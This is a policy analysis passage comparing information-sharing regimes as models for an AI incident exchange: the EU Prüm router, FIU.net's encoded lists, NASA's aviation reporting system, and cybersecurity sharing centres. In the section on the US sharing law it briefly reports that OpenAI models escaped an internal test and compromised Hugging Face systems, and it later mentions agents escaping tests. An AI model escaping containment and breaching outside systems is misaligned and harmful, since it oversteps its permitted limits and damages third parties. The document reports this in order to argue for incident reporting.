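The Commission justifies the router mainly on cost. In its 2021 assessment, it estimated that the router would cost about €9 million to build and €1.1 million a year to run, plus about €0.6 million for each country to connect. It expected the savings on direct links to repay the initial costs of the whole reform within two years. It also estimated that adding facial images and police records without a central component would cost member states around ten times as much. These are forecasts by the institution that proposed the router, but the hundred or so missing links support its basic argument.

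The router would also count searches and matches. Under the old system, the Commission had to ask each country for figures, and it found that the lack of reliable statistics was a major obstacle to judging whether Prüm worked. A supervisor could also use the router's counts to spot a country that searches far more than its neighbours.

The Commission considered storing some of the data centrally but dropped the idea. Governments strongly opposed it because they wanted to keep control of their records, and copying those records would have increased the risk to the people in them. The Commission rated the router as neutral for data protection because police were already entitled to make the same searches.

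That rating equates a legal right to search with the practical ability to do so. Officers who had to choose which countries to ask will be able to ask them all at once, so many more people's records will be compared. When a country first connects, it must compare its entire DNA database with everyone else's. In its *Feedback to the Roadmap to strengthen the automated data exchange* (2020), EDRi, an association of 44 European human rights groups, objected at the start to widening the automated exchange. Its *Respecting fundamental rights in the cross border investigation of serious crimes* (2022) criticised the scale that automation and a central model make possible, and called for a right to refuse requests for core data and police records.

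The Commission's own cost estimate supports the critics, because if a router makes each new type of data ten times cheaper to add, governments will add more types. The 2024 reform already adds facial images, an optional index of police records, and Europol. Europol will be able to search national databases with data it has received from countries outside the EU. The Commission considered Europol's participation worthwhile only if there was a router.

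Legislators met some of the objections. Searches of faces and police records must concern an offence punishable by at least a year in prison, and a human must decide whether to release core data. When Europol asks, the country holding the record can decide under the regulation whether to reply, and Europol must name the outside country that supplied the data. This is an important safeguard, given how some governments have used Interpol against their opponents. It is less clear how freely an official can refuse another member state, because the core data "shall be returned" once the conditions are met, subject to the human decision.

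### FIU.net and encoded lists

Sharing data is more delicate for financial intelligence units than for the police, because most of the people in their files have no conviction, and many are there only because a bank found a payment odd. Merely confirming that a unit has a file on someone can harm that person or warn a money launderer. But a unit often cannot tell which other countries' units to ask.

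FIU.net uses a technique called Ma3tch, short for "autonomous, anonymous analysis". A unit converts the names and birth dates in its files into short codes, using a calculation that cannot easily be reversed, and sends the resulting list, known as a filter, to other units. They encode their own files in the same way and look for matching codes. A unit that finds a match then asks the filter's owner for details through the network, and the owner can refuse. Prüm sends a query to the database being searched, whereas Ma3tch gives the searching unit a disguised version of the data, so the unit reveals nothing until it decides to follow up a match.

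The codes are deliberately short enough that different people can share one. If there are *m* possible codes and *n* people on the list, the chance that a person not on the list matches someone who is on it is about 1 − (1 − 1/*m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose a filter covers 100,000 people and another unit checks 50,000 names, none of which is on the list. The table shows the effect of code length in this simplified version, where each person has one code. The last column assumes someone tests the filter against a population register of 10 million people, including everyone on the list.

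| Code length | Possible codes | False matches among the 50,000 names | Share of matches from the register that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | About 1 million | About 4,500 | 10% |
| 30 bits | About 1 billion | About 5 | 99% |

With short codes, nine out of ten matches from the register would be wrong, which wastes investigators' time but gives the people on the list some cover. Longer codes remove almost all the false matches, and therefore almost all the anonymity. The holder of the filter can encode every name in the register and see which ones match, without reversing the calculation. A secret key can stop outsiders from doing this, but not the units themselves, which need the key to make legitimate comparisons. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the entries that lists have in common, avoids handing over a list that the recipient can test at will.

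Two people may share a name and birth date, so even a correct code match can point to the wrong person. A match to the right person shows only that another unit probably has a file on them, not why. Ma3tch therefore helps a unit decide which other units to ask, but a match is poor evidence of anything else.

Encoding would protect AI developers less than it protects people named in bank reports. There are millions of possible names, but only a handful of frontier developers and perhaps a few hundred plausible categories of flaw. A recipient could quickly encode every combination and match the results against the list to decode it.

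### The operator without a mandate

FIU.net has run since 2002, first as a project led from the Netherlands with European Commission funding. Europol took over its technical administration in January 2016. The financial intelligence units kept their own files, and the change seemed a sensible way to give a small network a permanent administrator.

In December 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, found the arrangement unlawful. Europol's founding regulation allows it to process data only on certain kinds of people, mainly suspects, convicted criminals, and people connected with them or their crimes. Many people in the units' reports fit none of these categories. Europol was only administering the network, but under EU law carrying data for others counts as processing it. The EDPS banned the processing but suspended the ban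 for a year so that the units would not lose the network immediately.

The Commission then took over FIU.net as interim operator. The EDPS (2020) welcomed the Commission's plans to develop the system and recommended that the law creating an EU anti-money-laundering supervisor give that body a specific legal basis for processing personal data. The EU set up the supervisor, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt, in 2024. Its founding regulation makes it responsible for hosting, running and developing FIU.net.

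The Prüm legislators avoided Europol's mistake by naming eu-LISA in the regulation as the processor for the router and Europol for the police records index. But the new authority, like Europol and unlike eu-LISA, has its own interest in the information, because it will coordinate joint analyses of cross-border cases and directly supervise some financial firms. That expertise may make it a better manager of the network, but the units will need to be confident that it looks only at what they have addressed to it.

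The EDPS's decision about Europol's powers could have halted the network without any leak or technical fault. The network was relatively easy to rescue because the files had never left the national units, so a new operator had to take over the connections but not a database. An AI exchange that kept its records with their owners would have the same advantage if its operator lost its funding or legal authority. It should still settle before it starts whether the operator may handle every kind of data that members will send, particularly if reports name users or the operator is a government body with powers over the companies.

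The case for a router is weaker in AI than in European policing, at least for now. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's pilot need only 15 links, and if their staff exchange written reports, a link may be little more than an agreement and an encrypted mailbox. Prüm's links were expensive because each one required making two national databases work together. AI exchanges would face similar costs if they grew to include dozens of countries that searched one another's records automatically. Judging by Eucaris, they should agree on a common format and software while they are still small, which would make direct links cheaper and a later router easier to add.

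## Aviation: confidential reports to a body that cannot punish

American aviation's main system for confidential safety reports avoids the conflict between collecting and supervising that FIU.net's new operator faces. Pilots and controllers send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the regulator receives the information only after NASA has removed the names. The system grew out of a 1974 crash. Six weeks earlier, another airline's pilots had narrowly avoided a similar one.

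### Flight 514 and the earlier near miss

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was heading for Washington National Airport when high winds there forced it to divert to Dulles. A controller cleared it for an approach to runway 12 while it was 44 miles out, and did not give a minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was safe only closer to the airport. He noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on the chart but decided it did not apply to his route. The Boeing 727 hit a mountain about 25 nautical miles from Dulles, killing all 92 people on board. This account comes from *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

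That October, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the airline as United. The airline had started an anonymous reporting programme in January and promised not to punish crews, and the pilots used it to report their descent. The airline investigated and contacted FAA staff at the Dulles tower. Its representative left believing that controllers would monitor such flights on radar unless they were too busy. Several of the airline's other pilots read the chart correctly, so the airline saw no need to recommend changes to the FAA. It sent its own crews a notice warning that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own, but TWA's pilots did not get it.

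NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), the reporting system's newsletter, attributes the failure to the lack of any system for passing such details to other airlines. This is true, but TWA and the US Air Force had also both told the FAA that pilots could misunderstand the phrase. The FAA had known about the confusion for several years without clearing it up, and the NTSB listed this as a contributing cause. Flight 514 might have been saved if airlines had had a channel for sharing such reports, or if the FAA had acted on the warnings.

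### Why NASA collects the reports

Witnesses told the NTSB that people did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and asked for a system that offered immunity. The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the FAA recognised that people would be reluctant to trust a programme run by the body that enforces the rules. It therefore asked NASA to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

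NASA is not financially independent of the FAA, which agreed to fund the system and also grants the immunity that encourages people to use it. If the FAA disliked the reports, it could cut the funding without learning who wrote them. If ASRS closed, pilots at many airlines could still report through their companies' own programmes. The loss would be greater for private pilots, who sent many of the 1,418 general aviation reports that NASA received in February 2026.

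### One report from submission to publication

A pilot who misunderstands a clearance and descends too early, as the October crew did, can fill in a form online or mail one to NASA. Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days and decide how fully to process it. If a controller has reported the same event, they combine the two accounts in one record.

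The analysts may telephone the pilot to clear up anything unclear on the form. They can do this because the system is confidential but not anonymous, which means NASA knows who sent a report until it has finished with it. This largely solves the problem NIST raised, that nobody can question an anonymous source.

NASA then removes the identifying details. It sends the pilot the top strip of the form as proof of submission, with the pilot's name and the date of receipt on it, and destroys the original report. After that, neither a hacker nor a court can get the name from NASA's files, but nobody can ask the pilot follow-up questions. NASA keeps a basic classification of every report, but only the coded records of reports it selects for full analysis go into a public database.

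If a report reveals a hazard, NASA sends a de-identified alert to an organisation that can deal with it. In 2023 an alert about confusing taxiway markings prompted Los Angeles airport to promise a larger painted "X" on the pavement, closer to the runway edge. NASA cannot order such changes, and it rarely issues alerts. From 2014 to 2023 it received about 928,000 reports and issued 1,556 alerts, roughly one for every 600.

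ASRS received about 400 reports a month on average when it began. A NASA newsletter says it now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, although the same newsletter lists 8,846 for February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of the February reports, while controllers sent 266 and mechanics sent 260.

### The limits of immunity

The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for a violation if they can use the returned strip to prove that they reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it. The violation must also have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years. The waiver excludes accidents, crimes and cases that reveal a lack of competence.

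The FAA can still record a violation it discovers by other means, and that finding could make the pilot ineligible for the waiver next time. The waiver also covers only FAA penalties, so it does not stop an employer from dismissing the pilot or a passenger from suing. But it does cover the FAA penalty that a licensed pilot has most reason to fear.

### Airline data and the move to a central store

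ASRS depends on what people notice and choose to report. In October 2007 the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which also uses data that aircraft record automatically. MITRE, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA, manages the data. Airlines contribute flight-recorder readings and staff reports, and analysts combine these with radar tracks, weather data and other records.

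In August 2006 a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed. FAA analysts then searched 5.4 million records and found 116 earlier wrong-runway events. In Rosenkrans's *Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)*, Jay Pardee, who ran the FAA's safety analysis office, said that any one airline's records would probably have revealed no more than one. But most of the records searched were already in three government databases, one of them ASRS. Collecting the reports had not been enough, because nobody had thought to look for this pattern.

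The first ASIAS study concerned a danger much like the one that destroyed Flight 514. Recorders showed clusters of ground-collision warnings near mountainous airports. Analysts laid the flight data over radar tracks and found that controllers had instructed some crews to make sharp turns and steep descents that could set off the warnings. Pilots who hear many needless warnings may hesitate when a real one comes. The study led a joint government and industry team to adopt three safety measures.

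ASIAS began as a hybrid. According to Rosenkrans, the source data in 2008 stayed physically with the airlines. Analysts could query the airlines' servers, but software there sent out only de-identified totals, encrypted and in one direction, and MITRE archived them. By 2013 the design looked more like a storing hub. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the US transport department's Office of Inspector General, describes airlines removing the names of crews and companies before submitting the data to MITRE. *Avionics and Aviation Communications Systems*, from a working group of the UN telecommunications agency (ITU), also lists ASIAS among the programmes that store flight data centrally.

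In 2015 the members agreed to let analysts combine data flight by flight, probably because totals are of limited use to an investigator. Totals may show that an airport had 40 ground warnings and 60 steep descents, but not whether the same flights had both. ASIAS reports that a 2021 study of faults in the radio signals that guide landings was possible only with data combined flight by flight.

More detailed records are also easier to identify. Somebody who knows the time and runway of a landing can often look up the flight, even if the airline has removed its name from the record. The airlines therefore now rely more on MITRE's conduct and the agreements it has signed than on de-identification to protect them. If an AI exchange promises members that their records will never leave their own servers, its analysts will probably ask for the same change.

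Members have considerable control over what MITRE does with the data. In 2013 a board of government bodies, airlines, manufacturers and unions had to approve every analysis. This reassures the airlines, but it also risks capture, because companies can help decide whether anyone studies a problem that would embarrass them.

The FAA's own inspectors could not use the confidential data to oversee airlines. In the Inspector General's survey, 74% of the inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS thought that access to national trends would improve their work. The FAA planned to widen access in 2010 but postponed this to 2015. HSToday reports that a follow-up audit found that inspectors still lacked access to national trends. Keeping individual airlines' data from inspectors is a reasonable concession to get airlines to participate, and MITRE's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing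 Aviation Safety* reports that ASIAS covers over 99% of US airline operations. Withholding national trends is harder to justify because they need not identify any airline.

### Reports between countries

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets common standards in annexes to the 1944 Chicago Convention. Annex 13 covers accident investigations, whose sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The country where an accident happens must notify the operator's country and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, which can then send representatives to the investigation. The countries deal with each other directly, though ICAO also receives a notice if the aircraft is above a certain size. Countries could adopt a similar rule for AI without first creating a hub. The rule could identify who receives a report, such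 as the developer's home country and the country where the harm occurred.

Annex 19, on safety management, requires countries to have both mandatory and voluntary systems for reporting incidents. ICAO cannot fine a country that falls short, and governments may notify ICAO that their practice differs from a standard.

EU Regulation 376/2014 goes further by requiring pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report events that could pose a significant risk, and sets a deadline for each step.

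| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A person reports an event | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| The organisation notifies the national authority | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| The organisation sends a preliminary analysis, if it has found a risk | 30 days after the person's report |
| The organisation sends its final analysis | Normally three months after the person's report |
| The national authority passes the record to the European Central Repository | 30 days after entering it in the national database |

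The European Commission manages the repository, a storing hub that aviation authorities in all member states can consult. National databases must not contain the personal details of the people involved.

European rules let a member state choose its aviation regulator to receive the reports, so the collector is not always separate from the enforcer, whereas in the United States ASRS keeps them apart. The rules instead protect reporters by law. Subject to national criminal law, authorities must not start proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they know about only from a report, and employers must not penalise the person who reported it. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. The European rules protect staff from their employers, which the FAA's waiver does not, but staff have to trust the regulator more.

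More than a dozen countries, including Britain, China and Singapore, have set up confidential systems similar to NASA's. Since 1989 the International Confidential Aviation Safety Systems Group (ICASS) has brought together the people who run these systems and helped others start them. It provides a forum for advice and common lessons but does not keep a central database of the original reports. Some countries also pool data. MITRE's *Asia Pacific Nations Collaborate to Improve Aviation Safety* describes a project modelled on ASIAS that began in 2017 and involves four countries and 12 industry organisations.

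Aviation thus shares much information across borders without sending a pilot's original confidential report abroad. Foreign airlines and regulators can read the de-identified version in NASA's public database. Publishing de-identified reports would suit many AI incidents, but not a flaw that attackers could still exploit, because the report would reveal the flaw even without the reporter's name.

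### Did the reports make flying safer?

NASA credits ASRS with a part in several improvements, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. It says the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

The statistics that people quote in support of data sharing do not establish that it reduced accidents. ASIAS cites an 83% fall in the fatal accident rate of US commercial aviation, but the industry reported that result in 2007, when ASIAS was only starting. After Flight 514, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA called for an incident reporting system, but it also ordered airlines to install ground-proximity warning systems and introduced new requirements for approach clearances. The warning systems may account for most of any later fall in the number of aircraft flying into mountains.

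Voluntary reports cannot provide accident or incident rates, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. The 2020 drop mostly reflects the collapse in air travel during the pandemic and doesn't show that each flight became safer. Immunity also biases the counts, because pilots have more reason to report a possible violation than a hazard that was nobody's fault. MITRE acknowledges this bias and treats airline staff's reports as signs of possible risk, to be used alongside data that don't depend on volunteers. Flight recorders can supply a rate, but only for the aircraft whose data reach the system. In 2013, ASIAS had recorder data for about 41% of US airline operations.

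Even good data do not prevent accidents if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that FAA data from January 2018 to February 2025 contained 4,067 encounters in which a helicopter on one of two nearby routes came within 1,000 feet of an aeroplane, including 348 in which they came within 500 feet. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that the FAA failed to act on recommendations from local controllers and helicopter operators.

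The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review available data as part of the probable cause, and poor data sharing between the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor. The NTSB wants the FAA to publish a database of close encounters and to notify the parties to a near collision while the relevant data still exist. Promising confidentiality does little to produce these records, because radar detects an encounter whether or not a pilot reports it.

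### Does the analogy with AI hold?

Singapore's proposal for cross-border AI reports uses aviation as a model, as do several earlier proposals that Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues collected in a review of AI incident reporting. The proposal closest to ASRS is Shrishak's *How to deal with an AI near-miss: Look to the skies* (2023). It calls for voluntary and confidential reports, simple forms, limited immunity from fines, and a database run by a trusted third party instead of a regulator. Reporters would get a receipt, like the strip NASA returns. A 2023 GovAI survey found wide support for the general idea, with 96% of 51 respondents agreeing that leading developers should report accidents and near misses to governments and to one another.

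Airlines fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so TWA's pilots could have used United's warning exactly as written. Frontier developers, by contrast, train their own models, and a fix for one may not work on another. Advocates can reply that many attacks work on several models, and that developers share suppliers, as the Irregular case showed. The comparison with aviation fits companies that use AI better than those that build it. Hundreds of businesses may depend on one model, much as many airlines fly one type of aircraft, and they could learn directly from each other's reports. Those reports would need to circulate quickly, because developers replace models far more often than airlines replace aircraft.

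Pilots also have a personal reason to report to NASA, because reporting can protect their licences. An AI engineer has no comparable licence to lose, so a waiver like the FAA's would offer little. The engineer has more to fear from an employer, so the European rule against retaliation is a better model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models.

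The immunity from fines that Shrishak proposes would help companies, but the FAA's conditions suit them badly. A pilot can misread a chart by accident, whereas a company usually releases a model deliberately, despite known weaknesses. A large developer with millions of users might also find it hard to go five years without a violation. Legislators would have to decide which corporate mistakes deserve leniency, with little guidance from the aviation rules.

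Immunity also gives companies little reason to report unless a regulator would otherwise penalise them, and many countries have no AI regulator with powers like the FAA's. Confidentiality may still encourage some reporting, because companies also fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a neutral third party collect reports under non-disclosure agreements and anonymise them. Someone would still have to act on the reports, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that existing regulators could deal with some of the harms revealed without new powers specific to AI. For example, a medical regulator could respond to a faulty diagnostic tool but might have no authority over the general-purpose model inside it.

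Anonymity is much easier to provide in aviation, where NASA handles thousands of reports a month, than among six frontier developers. Removing identifying details from reports would protect individual employees better than it would protect companies, particularly employees of the many businesses that use AI.

The most serious gap is that AI accidents can remain hidden. An airline cannot hide a crash, and the investigation of Flight 514 also brought the October near miss to public attention. AI may harm many people slightly, or leave evidence only in logs that a company controls. Advocates can fairly argue that this makes reporting more necessary, but Brundage and colleagues accept that sharing incidents would not by itself prove that a company had disclosed all of them. In aviation, reports can be checked against flight recorders, radar and independent investigations. Governments could do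 the same for AI only if they required developers to keep suitable logs and gave an independent investigator the right to demand them.

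## Cybersecurity: sector sharing centres and direct exchange between members

Cybersecurity teams already have many of the logs that an AI accident investigator would want. A bank's computers record the internet address behind an attack and the file it left, and software can send those details to other banks within minutes. Companies either report to a sharing centre for their industry or copy records directly between linked servers. A 2015 US law protects companies from lawsuits over this sharing, but Congress has let it lapse twice.

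### How a bank's warning reaches other banks

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a hub through which organisations in one industry warn each other about attacks. A 1998 presidential directive encouraged American industries to create ISACs, and the financial sector opened its centre, FS-ISAC, in 1999. Its members include banks, insurers and payment companies in more than 70 countries. They fund it through fees, and larger members pay more.

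Suppose a fake invoice installs a program that steals passwords from a bank's accounts department. The bank submits the file, the sender's address and a short description through a secure website, either under its own name or anonymously. The centre's analysts check the file, look for similar reports, remove anything that identifies the bank if it wants to stay anonymous, and judge how urgent the threat is. They then send members an alert that explains what to block. A large bank can load the technical details directly into its security systems, while a small one may have to rely on an employee reading the email.

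Banks have good reason to warn their competitors, since a thief who succeeds at one bank will probably try the next. Reporting an attack is also only mildly embarrassing, because it shows that criminals attacked the bank, not that the bank sold a faulty product. FS-ISAC is therefore a good model for sharing information about people who misuse AI systems, but a weaker one for reports about how the systems behave.

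### The Traffic Light Protocol

Sharing centres use the Traffic Light Protocol to show how widely a recipient may share a warning. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the protocol. It has four labels, one of which also has a stricter version.

| Label | Who may see the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it | A bank tells six investigators on a call that intruders are still in its payment system |
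| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A bank names a supplier that it suspects of sending out infected software |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know | A security company receives settings that block the attack and passes them to the banks it protects |
| GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public | Analysts describe a wave of fake invoices |
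| CLEAR | Anyone | A centre advises people to install a published repair |

A recipient who wants to share more widely must ask the source. The labels are easy to remember, but they provide only half of originator control, because they limit who may see the information but not how recipients may use it. A regulator could open an investigation based on an AMBER report without breaking the protocol. An AI exchange that included governments would need a separate rule on use. It should also be careful with plain AMBER, since a large developer can have millions of clients.

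### Three ways to connect the computers

Computers need a common format and a method of delivery to exchange data automatically. STIX is a format for describing attacks and the people behind them. TAXII is a set of rules for sending those descriptions from one server to another. MITRE, which also manages US airlines' shared data, developed both for the US Department of Homeland Security.

TAXII's designers described three sharing models: hub and spoke, peer to peer, and source and subscriber. In source and subscriber, one organisation publishes and the rest only receive, as when a company sells lists of dangerous internet addresses to its customers. All three models can use the same format, so choosing a format does not commit anyone to a hub.

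NIST's 2014 draft of its sharing guide, Special Publication 800-150, lists trade-offs in speed and quality, as well as in the number of connections and the risk of a single point of failure. A hub can combine reports, add context and remove names, but a delay at the hub affects every member. Peer-to-peer exchange is faster, though each member may have to handle several data formats.

Speed matters more now than it did in 2014. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that hackers can use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. If a human analyst takes a day to review a report, the warning may arrive too late. Unreviewed reports arrive sooner but can overwhelm the recipient with details of little use, so a sensible exchange would send technical data at once and the analysis later.

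### Direct exchange with MISP

MISP, a free program for sharing threat data, began in the Belgian military in 2011. An organisation runs its own MISP server or uses one that belongs to somebody it trusts. To link two servers, the administrator of one creates an account for the other server, which uses it to collect new records or deliver its own. Each side keeps a copy of what it receives and can still search it if the link breaks.

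The owner of a record chooses how widely it may be shared, and the software usually lowers that setting by one step when another server copies the record.

| Owner's setting | What happens when a linked server copies the record |
|---|---|
| Your organisation only | The linked server does not receive it |
| This community only | The copy becomes "your organisation only", so it stops with the organisation that collected it |
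| Connected communities | The copy becomes "this community only", so it can travel one step further |
| All communities | The copy can keep travelling |
| Sharing group | Only the organisations on a named list may see it |

A British AI institute could use the second setting to share a record with its American counterpart without sending it to everyone linked to the American server. Other organisations can suggest corrections, but only the one that created the record can change the original.

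These limits depend on the recipient running the software honestly. A server's administrator can read the records on it and copy them into an email, and the data's owner cannot force anyone to delete a copy. MISP has the same weakness as Interpol's restrictions, but it has no central office that could suspend an offender, so the only sanction is for the other servers to disconnect.

MISP networks are less decentralised in practice than the software allows. Many small organisations use a server run by a national security team or an industry group, so the network is partly a set of linked hubs. This is a reasonable compromise for organisations without the staff to run their own server, but the security of their records then depends on the host.

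### The government's hub loses its data

In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security opened a free national hub, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). An indicator is a piece of technical evidence of an attack, such as a harmful file's digital fingerprint. A participant's computer sends indicators to a server at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which removes irrelevant personal information and forwards them to the other participants. CISA names the sender only if the sender agrees.

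The department's Inspector General reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through AIS fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that participation was at its lowest level since 2017. CISA attributed the fall in indicators to a major federal agency that had stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns. The Inspector General also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supplied data. A 2020 audit had found that indicators often lacked the context recipients needed to act on them.

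The number of indicators is a poor measure of value, since a million outdated addresses may help less than one good description of an attack. But if CISA's explanation is right, a single agency had been supplying most of the data, so the hub depended on it far more than one would guess from the list of participants. A hub can lose most of its value when its main contributor stops sharing, even if its servers still work. An AI exchange with six developers would be at greater risk, particularly if one of them found most of the flaws.

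### The sharing law and its expiry dates

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers sharing with the federal government and between companies. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), it protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share threat indicators. Antitrust protection would be particularly useful to AI developers, who compete directly with one another.

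The Act expired after ten years, on 30 September 2025, and remained lapsed during the government shutdown that followed. Congress revived it in November, but it lapsed again for a few days around the start of February 2026. The next extension ran to the end of September. A further law, approved on 2 September, moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026).

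Few politicians oppose the Act. A House committee voted unanimously to extend it to 2035, and a bipartisan Senate bill would do the same. But Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will not accept a long renewal without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Much of his complaint concerns the past conduct of CISA, an agency that shares its initials with the Act. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of conflating the two.

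In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year extension of the information sharing law in the annual defence bill. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the bill contains one but the Senate version does not.

It is uncertain how much damage the lapses have done. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. His account is credible because established members have contracts, habits and personal contacts that survive a short gap in the law. A new AI exchange would have none of these, so an uncertain law could hurt it more. One of Peters's bills would have made the protection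 retroactive for the first lapse, but a company's lawyers cannot rely on retroactive protection when they decide whether to send a report.

The Act would also leave some AI data unprotected. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he wants Congress to add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone queries a model heavily to train an imitation. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The addresses and stolen credentials in such a case look like ordinary threat indicators, but an explanation of why a model escaped its test is harder to fit into the definition. A test result about biological weapons probably falls outside it.

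### Losing federal money and avoiding federal listeners

The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) serves state and local governments, many of which have fewer than five dedicated security employees. The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs it and relied heavily on federal money for about two decades. CISA cut the funding in March 2025 and ended its agreement with the centre on 30 September, the day the 2015 Act first expired. The centre survived by charging members, which puts the cost on the small towns that most need help.

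In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security announced a trial of OpenAI's technology to help these governments find and rank weaknesses, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). The help may be valuable, but a centre that came to depend on one developer's tools might hesitate to share an unflattering report about that developer.

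Telecoms companies already had a sharing centre, the Communications ISAC, but it sits inside CISA and they wanted one that the government did not host. In May 2026 eight companies, including AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Comcast, launched the Communications Cybersecurity ISAC (C2 ISAC), whose internal channels exclude government agencies. Mark Clancy, T-Mobile's chief security officer and a board member of the new centre, said companies deliberated more about what to share when public bodies were present. He said they had held back minor signs of trouble that later turned out to be "connected to bigger activity" (quoted in Teleinfo Today, *Private ISAC By U.S. Telecom Giants For AI-Led Cyberattacks*, 2026).

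Clancy has a new organisation to promote, but his account is plausible because a company may not want an agency to read its first guess about an intrusion. He plans to pass the useful parts on to the government after companies have discussed them. The drawback is that the same companies decide which parts are useful, even when a report would reveal their own negligence. The new centre works alongside the old one, and Clancy accepts that eight companies are too few to make it fully effective.

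For AI, this favours two levels of sharing. Developers could discuss an unexplained failure among themselves and send a confirmed account to an AI institute by a set deadline. Without the deadline, they could use the private discussion as an excuse not to report.

### The AI centre still on paper

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across critical industries. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the centre would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo" with no timetable, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The government does not appear to have opened the centre since.

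IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, had already argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that a new centre is unnecessary. It points out that AI is one of many tools attackers use and that phishing, for example, has no ISAC of its own. Existing centres already discuss AI threats, and the government could send them its intelligence today. Andersen also said he wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had.

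IT-ISAC would lose some of its role to a new centre, but it is right that existing centres should handle attacks that use AI. A bank needs to hear about a convincing fake voice from the same people who warn it about fake invoices. The argument is much weaker for attacks on AI systems, such as model theft, and for failures of the systems themselves, such as an agent escaping from a test. Those concern a few developers and their testers, who need specialist knowledge that a general centre may lack. A special group within IT-ISAC might be enough if developers joined it and could control who read their reports.

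There is some evidence that specialists want more than the present arrangements provide. *AI Security Priorities*, the July 2026 agenda, drew on structured interviews with more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society, followed by a workshop. Participants scored possible priorities for importance and cost-effectiveness, and information and incident sharing came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets. Specialists then wrote a section on each priority.

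This was a small consultation of selected experts, so the exact ranks deserve little weight. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, the testing company at the centre of the 2026 breaches. The paper discloses that some of its recommendations, including auditing and adversarial testing, could bring the company business, but it does not list information sharing among them. Reviewers without a financial interest also checked the work for bias. The consultation is reasonable evidence that insiders consider sharing important, but it does not establish whether they need a new hub.

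### Gold Eagle

The government has moved faster to address the related problem of AI systems finding software vulnerabilities in large numbers. Several people may report the same flaw while its developer struggles to keep up. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with other agencies. The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, opened in mid-July. Participation is voluntary, and the White House did not say which AI developers had joined, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

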